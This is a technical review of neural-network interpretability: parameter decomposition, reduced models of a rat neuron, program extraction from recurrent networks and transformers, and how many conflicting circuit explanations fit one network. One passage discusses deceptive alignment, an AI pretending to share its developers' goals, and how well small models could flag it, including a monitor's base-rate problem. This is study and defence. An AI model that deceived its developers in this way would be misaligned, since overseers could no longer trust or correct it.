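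where *D* measures the difference. With these two losses alone, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution. The simplicity loss prevents this by penalising the singular values of the active components' matrices, which favours components of low rank that use few layers. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, since it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.

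Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks for which they had good candidates for the true mechanisms. In a version of the toy model of superposition with five inputs and two hidden dimensions, each column of the weight matrix represents one input, so the components should match the columns. Their directions matched almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is an exact match. A singular value decomposition could have found only two components. But the recovered columns were about 11% too short. Since the components still added up to the original matrix, the missing part must have been in other components. In a version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions, the directions matched similarly well and the columns were about 6% too short.

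The second network computed *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units, so each unit was used in several calculations. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. To test the components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but sharply if they removed those components. Some components also contained part of a second function, and removing these caused larger errors whenever the second function was in use.

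The third network spread the 50 units over two layers, and the method recovered components that spanned both. More of these components mixed two functions than in the single-layer network. Braun and colleagues partly attribute this to the fixed number of active components, which can force the method to divide one function among several components.

The method's developers considered it suitable only for toy models. Each component is as large as the whole network, so splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require 280 billion numbers. The method often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution, and the smallest superposition model worked only after a change to how the program calculated attributions. The simplicity loss may also penalize a calculation more when a network spreads it across several layers than when it does the same calculation in one.

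### Testing components by removing them at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by building every weight matrix from rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

The vector *v*_c determines the input direction the subcomponent responds to, and *u*_c determines what it writes to the output. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to specify. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition. A full component may consist of several subcomponents, possibly in different layers, and the researchers have to group these subcomponents afterwards.

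They also replaced gradient estimates with a direct test. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict every subcomponent's causal importance *g*, a number between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies each subcomponent by a random strength between *g* and 1 and checks whether the network's output stays the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. A further loss pushes the importances towards zero, so a subcomponent should keep a high value only if the output depends on it. Researchers don't have to choose the number of active components in advance.

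Testing subcomponents at random strengths catches a mistake that only removing them completely would miss. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to an output. Removing both has no effect, so they might look unimportant. But at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they add 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 instead of 0, and the method can avoid this error only by marking both as important.

The method recovered the expected mechanisms in all of Braun and colleagues' toy models and avoided the shortened columns. It also succeeded on two harder toy models where the earlier method failed. The researchers knew which subcomponents belonged together in all of these models, so the results did not show how to group subcomponents in an ordinary network.

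### Decomposing a small language model

The first decomposition of a full language model appeared in April 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

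Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a harder test to the random one. A search procedure varies the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to find the combination that damages the output most, and training reduces that damage. A new penalty on frequently used subcomponents encourages the method to separate unrelated functions. The group had seen signs that some subcomponents had two functions, one when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

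The result had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and the network needed an average of 205 of them for each token. The table shows how well different versions predicted new text. The last column shows what share of its training the original network had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the network | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
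| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the subcomponents with non-zero importance lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 21%. An explanation based on them would therefore leave out a noticeable part of what the network learned late in training.

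The worst-case results were much weaker. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, when the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. So most combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are fairly harmless, but some are not. The group accepts that the decomposition is not robust to a long search and argues that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable.

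Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. In the second layer, one query subcomponent responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responded to the word "it". Together they helped the network detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair directed attention to the previous few tokens. Its effect was strongest at short distances and appeared in several attention heads, although analysing whole heads would have attributed most of this behaviour to one head. When the group removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing the one from this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

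To measure interpretability more systematically, the group gave a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active features at a time, but only when the group ignored importances below 0.1. A good score shows that the texts activating a subcomponent have something in common, but not what the subcomponent computes. The automatic labels also missed the roles of some subcomponents, including two query subcomponents that responded mainly just after the first token of a text.

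The decomposition predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active parts. When the group trained both kinds of model on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although it depended less on the choice of objective. The group also reports editing the network's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, as a proof of concept.

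### Are the components unique?

Different sets of components can add up to the same original weights. For example, a matrix that copies two inputs unchanged can be split into one piece that copies the first input and one that copies the second, or into one that copies their average to both outputs and one that carries their difference. If only one input is non-zero at a time, each example needs one piece of the first split but both pieces of the second, so the minimality loss is lower for the first. If the inputs vary together in every direction, neither split has an advantage.

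The components therefore depend on the data as well as the weights. Braun and colleagues would treat the whole copying operation as a single component in the second case, since dividing it would serve no purpose in their method. Methods based on rank-one pieces have to divide it anyway and rely on regrouping the pieces later. The 2026 study provides a grouping procedure but seldom uses it, because most subcomponents seemed interpretable on their own.

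The strongest evidence that the decomposition is not arbitrary is that the number of subcomponents in use changes little when the method has more or fewer available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available number from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count uses a slightly different definition from the one that gave 9,972. A larger transcoder, by contrast, usually splits broad features into narrower ones, so its list of features depends on a size that the researcher chose. The strength test discourages such splitting here. If the method split one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important for each input, the other nine could still switch on and make the output too large.

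Finding the same number of parts in each run is a weaker result than finding the same parts, because two runs could divide a matrix into the same number of different pieces. The outcome also depends on how much weight the researchers give each of the five losses, and they are not confident that their choices are the best. Researchers can compare the components with known mechanisms in toy models, but they have no list of known mechanisms for a language model. The group notes that even the existence of true mechanisms is a philosophical assumption.

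### How far this is a reduction to effective parameters

The language model's decomposition reduces the number of parameters needed for each token, but not the total. A subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a feed-forward matrix, so the 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. Each token needs 205 subcomponents on average, which contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1–3% of the original total. The subcomponents needed change from token to token, and an additional neural network has to predict them.

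The usual kind of reduction finds one small set of effective parameters for all the quantities of interest, whereas this method finds a set for each token. The subcomponents that a token does not need resemble null directions, since changing the weights along them has little effect on that token's output. They meet a stricter condition than ordinary null directions because the output should stay about the same even when they are removed completely, not only when the weights change very slightly. Judging each token separately also allows the method to keep a direction that matters on very few inputs, which curvature-based editing can discard. Training still minimises an average error, so the method may fail to separate mechanisms that rarely occur in its training data.

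Unlike the interaction basis, parameter decomposition depends on arbitrary choices among weights that compute exactly the same function, because its components have to add up to the weights in the network's file. For the two-weight network, components of the setting (2, 3) differ from components of (1, 6), although both settings compute 6*x*. Some quantities calculated from the components avoid this problem. In an attention head, the strength of the interaction between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent depends on the product of their *u* vectors, which stays the same when the head's internal coordinates change. These interaction strengths are better candidates for effective parameters than the vectors.

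Local Loss Landscape Decomposition also looks for directions in weight space that only a few inputs use, but it reconstructs each example's gradients instead of the weights (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). This makes it closer to the Fisher matrix, which is an average of products of gradients. The method works with similar information before averaging hides the differences between inputs.

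Researchers can also restrict a decomposition to the behaviour they want to explain. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a decomposition that recovers only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation than a full decomposition. Choosing those inputs is part of choosing the quantities of interest, and a narrow set could reduce both the total number of components and the number in use at once.

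## Replacing a complex model by a small readable one for a single task

If the inputs of interest are narrow enough, an analyst may be able to fit a much smaller model to the original's behaviour under one stated condition and read that model instead of taking apart the original weights. The LessWrong essay on model reduction recommends this approach to AI researchers. Its author thinks a reduced model can usually have only two of three qualities (accuracy, readability and generality) and would give up generality. The evidence comes from a study of rat neurons that the author worked on.

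### A neuron reduced to three features

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) studied large cells in the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers. Each cell receives thousands of signals a second through synapses, which are contact points along its branches. Excitatory synapses make the cell more likely to fire a spike, the brief electrical pulse that is its output, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. The study covered only one narrow condition, the movement of a single whisker on an anaesthetised rat.

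Experimenters cannot easily record all of a living cell's inputs at once, so the group reduced a detailed simulation instead. The simulation used seven neuron models, which were based on the shapes of five real cells and had different densities of ion channels. The group placed each model at 81 positions in a simulated piece of cortex and ran 1,000 trials for each of nine whiskers at every position, or 729,000 trials per model.

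It then looked for features of the input that predict a spike. The group sorted active synapses by type, by how long ago they had been active (in steps of 1 millisecond) and by their distance from the cell body (in steps of 50 micrometres). A weighted count of these synapses gives what the group calls the weighted net input:

$$\mathrm{WNI}(t)=\sum_{s}\sum_{\tau,\,z} n_s(z,\,t-\tau)\;w_s(\tau)\;v_s(z)$$

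Here *n*ₛ is the number of synapses of type *s* (excitatory or inhibitory) at distance *z* that were active τ milliseconds before time *t*. The temporal filter *w*ₛ weights them by time, and the spatial filter *v*ₛ weights them by distance. The sum goes back 80 milliseconds and out to 1,300 micrometres, which makes 80 · 26 · 2 = 4,160 counts. Because time and distance have separate filters, the model needs only 2 · (80 + 26) = 212 weights for these counts. The group simplified the filters further by making them smooth.

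The fitted filters are easy to describe. A synapse matters less the further it is from the cell body, and hardly at all beyond 500 micrometres. Excitatory synapses count most if they were active about 4 milliseconds earlier, and inhibitory ones about 9 milliseconds earlier. Most of the remaining errors occurred just after a spike, when the cell is harder to excite, so the group subtracted a penalty that depends on the time since the last spike:

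$$P(\text{spike at } t)=g\bigl(\mathrm{WNI}(t)-\text{penalty}(t-t_{\text{last}})\bigr)$$

The curve *g*, which turns the result into a probability, also comes from the simulations. All seven neuron models gave similar filters, penalties and curves. The spatial filters differed slightly, and these differences mostly correlated with the thickness of the cell's main branch.

Since the weighted net input is a sum, the group could separate it by source. When the whisker that corresponds to the neuron's position moved, the first extra input came from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. When neighbouring whiskers moved, most of the extra input came from a group of cells deep in the cortex. When the group removed those cells' response to the whisker from the reduced models, the neuron responded more weakly, especially to neighbouring whiskers. The group had seen the same effect in an earlier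 experiment on living rats.

The three features (spatial filter, temporal filter and penalty) describe how the cell's inputs and recent spikes affect its output, and are not combinations of the detailed model's parameters. In the factorisation φ(θ) = φ̃(ψ(θ)), ψ compresses parameters such as ion channel densities, whereas the small model compresses the input. The filter weights are parameters of the small model, but unlike in the 12-parameter growth-factor model, no formula relates them to the original parameters.

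### What the 97% measures

The LessWrong essay reports that the three features predicted the cell's responses with 97% accuracy. The journal article gives the figure as 96.7%, the share of simulated trials in which the reduced and detailed models agreed on whether the cell fired at all within 25 milliseconds of the whisker's movement. This comparison did not involve a living cell. The best of the seven neuron models scored 96.7%, the average was 90.9%, and the lowest was 85.0%.

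Accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how often the cell fires. If it fired in 5% of trials, a model that never predicted firing would be right 95% of the time. In one check, Bast and colleagues picked out 179 trials with a calcium spike, a large electrical event in the cell's branches. The cell fired in 87% of these trials, and the reduced model was right in 86% of them, so always predicting firing would have worked about as well.

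A better measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a spike than to one without. A model that gives every case the same score gets 0.5, however rare spikes are. The first neuron model reached 0.949 with the weighted net input alone and 0.990 with the penalty. Across all seven neuron models, the median at the peak of the response was 0.97 and the lowest value was 0.93. Response probability also varied across whiskers and positions in nearly the same way in the reduced and detailed models (correlation 0.97). A model that always made the same prediction could not achieve either result, so the reduced model captures when the cell fires.

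### From recurrent networks to programs

An earlier study produced small readable models of artificial networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks on simple tasks and converted them into short Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after each item:

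$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i)$$

where *x*ᵢ is the current item and *y*ᵢ the output. For each task, the group searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes on test data.

Even the smallest networks had weights that looked random, partly because of parameter symmetries. If the update is linear, *h*ᵢ = *Wh*ᵢ₋₁ + *Vx*ᵢ + *b*, any invertible matrix *A* can change the coordinates of the hidden state without affecting the output:

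$$W'=AWA^{-1},\quad V'=AV,\quad b'=Ab,\quad U'=UA^{-1}$$

where *U* is the matrix through which the output depends on the state. The group's method, called MIPS, uses this freedom to find a simple version of the network. It chooses *A* so that *W* is as close to diagonal as possible, which means that each hidden number affects few others. It then simplifies *V*, removes an unnecessary part of the bias and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

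The effect is clearest in a network that adds up its last five inputs. Without the simplification, the extracted program has five variables with updates such as *b* − *c* − *d* − *e* + *x* + 480. After the simplification, the first variable stores the newest number, each of the others takes the previous value of the one before it, and the output is the sum of all five. The method works less well when the update is non-linear, because it ignores the non-linear parts when calculating *W*.

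The next step replaces the hidden states with integers or bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form 1.5*k* + 0.2, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the program can store *k* instead. The network then becomes a table of states and transitions, and the method searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition, the method showed that the network stored two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network.

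MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, and it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The test included only tasks that the networks could learn perfectly, so the score measures only how well MIPS extracts an algorithm from a working network. Some extractions failed because noise or non-linearity obscured the pattern of integers. Others failed because the network used continuous quantities, for instance to find the most frequent number in a list.

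### Later work on extracting programs

Later researchers have relaxed some of these restrictions. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) also turns a recurrent network into a table of states and transitions. It treats two input sequences as the same state when they produce the same hidden activations, because the network can no longer distinguish them.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to transformers, but only to a type designed for the purpose. In this Discrete Transformer, every internal variable is a single number stored in its own place. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small networks, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic. During training, the choice of which number to copy or use gradually becomes all-or-nothing. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared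 with 21 for MIPS. They also closely reproduced five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. The approach can't explain an existing language model, because it requires training a new model with the restricted design.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced only attention heads in existing language models. For each head, they showed another language model examples of where the head attended and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. They scored the overlap between predicted and real patterns from 0 to 1 and chose the best function for each head from all the functions written. The average overlap was 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.79 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, although a table in the paper's appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2.

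Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with these functions in place of the real attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by as little as 14%, and replacing 30–40% did little harm on multiple-choice tests. Their comparison with deleting heads weakens their conclusion that the functions almost completely capture what those heads do. In GPT-2, deleting heads harmed test scores about as little as replacing them until roughly half were gone, and in the smaller TinyLlama model the same was true for the first third. Many of the replaced heads mainly attend to the first token and may contribute little to the output. Predictions of ordinary text are better evidence for the functions, because there replacing heads did less damage than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and the larger Llama model.

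### Whether one condition is enough

The LessWrong essay applies the lesson from neuroscience to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The author suggests that preventing this would mainly require knowing what a model does when deception would be useful to it, and that a small model of its behaviour in those situations might be simple enough to reason about. The author had not tested this idea, and warns that some behaviours may have no simple description and that language models are far larger than single neurons.

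The method is worth trying on artificial networks because researchers can record every activation and rerun the network as often as they like, which the neuroscientists could do only in simulation. Another reason is that explaining the whole network may be infeasible. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning can learn from each other, cites results that, at least in the worst case, a complete account of a network's circuits can require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

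But an experimenter who moves a whisker knows exactly when the condition holds, whereas nobody has a full list of the situations in which deception would be useful to a language model. A list based on known examples would omit the situations nobody has thought of. Building the reduced model also requires examples of deception, which may be rare. Suppose a model deceived its users in one of every 1,000 such situations. If a reduced model caught 95% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones, only about 2% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive.

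A model can also predict well without reflecting the mechanism. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease whose side effects include headaches. Headaches might therefore help predict which patients' symptoms improve, but curing the headaches would not bring the symptoms back. A causal explanation has to keep predicting correctly when someone intervenes.

The reduced neuron models meet this standard for one kind of intervention, since they correctly predicted the effect of silencing a source of input. But they cannot predict the effect of changing the cell itself. When Bast and colleagues removed NMDA receptors, which respond non-linearly to input, from one detailed model, they had to refit the filters, and the new ones gave less weight to distant synapses and covered a shorter period. The original filters had therefore included the receptors' effects without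 showing that the receptors were involved. A reduced model of a language model might likewise predict how the language model's answers change with the prompt but not how they change after further training.

The author advises concentrating on the computation and worrying less about how the system implements it, since seven different neuron models turned out to compute much the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found two implementations that give the same outputs. Their network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, as *x*ₜ₋₁ + ReLU(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁). When they removed the parts that do arithmetic and trained a new network, it learned to find the larger number and copy it. An analyst who looked only at inputs and outputs could not tell which method a network used.

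A reduced model may also fail outside the condition it was built for. Bast and colleagues say their model cannot account for bursts of several spikes, which are more common when rats are awake. They expect other conditions to need additional features and separate reductions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found similar failures in artificial networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they trained transformers on balanced parentheses and code completion, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on tests of generalisation than on familiar kinds of input. In some cases the simplified version generalised better than the original, so an analyst who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original generalised.

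*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers kept only the two directions in which a small network's activations varied most. The network could still identify an easy feature of its input perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. Testing only the easy feature would have led them to conclude that two were enough.

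The LessWrong author proposes using different reduced models for different conditions. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay otherwise doubtful about mechanistic interpretability, also says that simplified models could realistically make reliable predictions about new situations, provided those predictions are limited in scope. But someone has to know which reduced model applies. Researchers can see whether a rat is awake, whereas a language model may enter a new condition without any visible sign, and the old reduced model would keep producing predictions. Running the original model alongside it would reveal any disagreement, but only after the original had produced the unexpected output.

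## How reduction compares with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe a network's parts, while model reduction can produce a small model of one condition that predicts what the network will do without describing any of them. The table compares the two approaches on five points.

| | Model reduction | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | The map from parameters to predictions | The parts and activations of one trained network |
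| What stays fixed | The quantities of interest and the tolerance, while the parameters vary | The trained weights and the behaviour to explain, while researchers alter components |
| Measure of error | Distance between the predictions of the reduced and original models | Change in the output when researchers remove or replace components |
| Uniqueness | An exact reduction determines the number of effective parameters but not which coordinates to use, and approximate reductions can differ | The usual tests can accept many conflicting explanations |
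| Size reached | Complete reductions of models with hundreds of parameters, and approximate rankings of directions in networks with billions | Complete enumeration in networks with about ten units, and circuits for single tasks in networks with billions of parameters |

For the two-weight network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, a mechanistic account would be that the hidden unit doubles the input and the output weight triples the result. This is true of these weights but not of the weights 1 and 6, which compute the same function. A reduction treats both settings as the same model, 6*x*, and discards the doubling and tripling as an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Both accounts are correct, because the mechanistic account describes a particular network and the reduction describes what all equivalent settings have in common.

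The two approaches measure error differently for the same reason. An analyst checks a reduction by comparing its predictions with the original model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement behavioural faithfulness. They also require explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The model 6*x* reproduces the behaviour perfectly but has no intermediate step to compare with the hidden unit.

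Like a reduction, a mechanistic explanation requires choices in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the interpreter also has to choose how to measure precision.

### How many explanations fit one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They divide the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its units compute. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for groups of units that could carry out its steps.

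Researchers test a circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gives the network's answers. To test an algorithm, they intervene on both it and the network and check whether the effects are the same. They give one of the algorithm's intermediate variables the value it would have for a different input, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compare the outputs. The resulting measure is called intervention interchange accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

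The group needed a tiny network so that they could count the explanations. Theirs had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network had only 18 connections between units, so a computer could try every circuit. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

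The group then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. More than one interpretation can fit. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.3 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. Either interpretation is acceptable if the units that follow are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. This is an undercount, because the search ignored gates that might span several units.

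The second strategy did no better. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1. The group tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two strategies conflict, because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

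When the group widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Giving the network more to do had the opposite effect, because an explanation that has to cover more behaviour is more constrained. With three units in each hidden layer, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. The repressilator, a synthetic gene circuit, similarly lost its redundancies as the observed outputs included more proteins.

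A language model has far more behaviour to explain than an XOR network, so these counts may not apply to it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had three units each. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. But the layers they searched were as narrow as the XOR network's, so the result is weak evidence about wide layers.

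This is non-identifiability of explanations, which differs from non-identifiability of parameters. In the XOR experiments, the researchers knew every weight and could compute every activation, but they still could not determine which description was correct. Removing parameter symmetries would not have helped.

The problem also goes beyond choosing coordinates for a reduced model. A formula can convert between descriptions that use the effective parameters *c* and 2*c*, but no formula reconciles the claim that a unit computes OR with the claim that it computes AND. Approximate reductions can also conflict, as the two reductions of the adaptation model do. Data can help to choose between those reductions because they make different errors, whereas the 85 circuits make no errors on the tested inputs.

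### Replies to the problem of many explanations

A pragmatic reply is to accept several explanations and judge each by how well it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues mention a recent dispute over a method for locating algorithms in networks. Critics objected that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that people could still use its explanations to predict and manipulate the network.

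Another reply is to make the tests stricter. In these experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. They also suggest checking explanations against several complementary criteria. But they accept that it may be impossible to narrow the candidates to one explanation. Similarly, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

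Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that a successful network has a unique true explanation, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. In their version, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer but was wrong.

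The XOR results weaken this argument when the tests only distinguish "true" from "false", because thousands of conflicting explanations then pass perfectly. A stricter comparison would exclude many of them. In the example with activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, "the unit counts how many inputs are 1" predicts three levels, but OR and AND do not. However, stricter tests tend to require longer explanations. Only a complete record of the computation is guaranteed to match every activation exactly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such a record too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation.

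Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should not affect the algorithm. They then measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as likely to resemble the other network more closely as to resemble its own variants more closely, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. The score is 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

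They first tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two counted the numbers, and each program had 100 variants. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

The second test used language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The congruity scores matched this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2.

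This method could let researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. It doesn't determine which of several conflicting explanations of a single network is correct, because it compares networks with each other. For language models, it also relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and the XOR experiments suggest there may be many circuits to choose from.

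### Testing the learning coefficient against a circuit

If a component matters for a task, deleting it should change the network's predictions, and so should changing its weights. Circuit researchers measure the effect of deletion, while the Fisher matrix and the local learning coefficient describe the effect of changing the weights. Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether the two kinds of measurement agree in the language model Pythia-1B, using 154 copies saved during training (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, 2026).

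The task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. A known algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. The model chose the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time, mostly because it often opened a new bracket instead, which was usually also allowed.

Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit by deleting and altering components, without using measurements of the weights' sensitivity. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). As a check, they removed the stack-encoding part of the activity from the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random parts of the same dimension left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

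They then measured how quickly the predictions change when each component's weights move. One measure, the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, adds up the sensitivities in all directions. Another counts the directions whose sensitivity is above a threshold, which is roughly what the learning coefficient does when the loss rises quadratically.

At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficients ranked the components in a similar order to the effects of deleting them (rank correlation 0.64). Changes in the Fisher trace during training also tended to coincide with changes in the deletion effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's overall loss, weight scale and training step. But much of this second correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, because replacing each component's deletion effect with the median for all components only lowered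 it to 0.50.

The count of sensitive directions was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own deletion effect and at only 0.13 with the median. But for the 26 circuit components, which matter most for the task, the correlation with their own deletion effects was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other 118.

Ji and colleagues propose that circuit components become more important by growing stronger along directions that already mattered. The same can happen in the two-weight network. If training raises the product *ab* from 1 to 6, deleting the hidden unit causes 36 times as much squared error as before, but the network has one effective parameter throughout.

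Another measure, the sensitivity of the predictions to a small change in the strength of a component's output, had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of deleting the component. Some agreement is expected, because deleting a component also changes the strength of its output, reducing it to zero.

Redundancy between components caused another mismatch between Fisher traces and the effects of deletion. Deleting all eight attention heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the total from deleting each one alone. During training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

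The study also casts doubt on some uses of the learning coefficient in large models. With standard settings, the usual sampling procedure moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer sampled the neighbourhood of the trained network. Ji and colleagues avoided this by restricting the changes to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. Within this region, they found no gap between sensitive and insensitive directions, so the number of effective parameters depended heavily on the threshold, as in other sloppy models. Over one range, lowering the threshold a hundredfold increased the number about sixteenfold.

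These results come from one model and one artificial task. For brackets in natural text, where the group had not identified a circuit, the correlation at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

### What a reduced model explains

Closer agreement between these measurements would not settle whether a reduced model explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want causal explanations that lead from input to output without gaps. One of their examples is a metal rod that expands when heated. We can cite the law that metals expand with heat, by an amount that depends on a coefficient of expansion, or we can say that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Only the second is a causal, mechanistic explanation. The coefficient of expansion is much like an effective parameter, since we can use it to predict the rod's length without referring to atoms.

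Reduction aims to find what is sufficient to produce the behaviour. In the 12-parameter growth-factor model, for instance, a direct link between the proteins C3G and Erk replaces a chain of reactions. Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, uses this example to show that a reduced model may tell us little about what exists in the world. The parameter for the link looks like the rate of a single reaction, but in the full model it represents a combination of several rates. Its meaning therefore depends on the model it appears in, even if its value stays the same.

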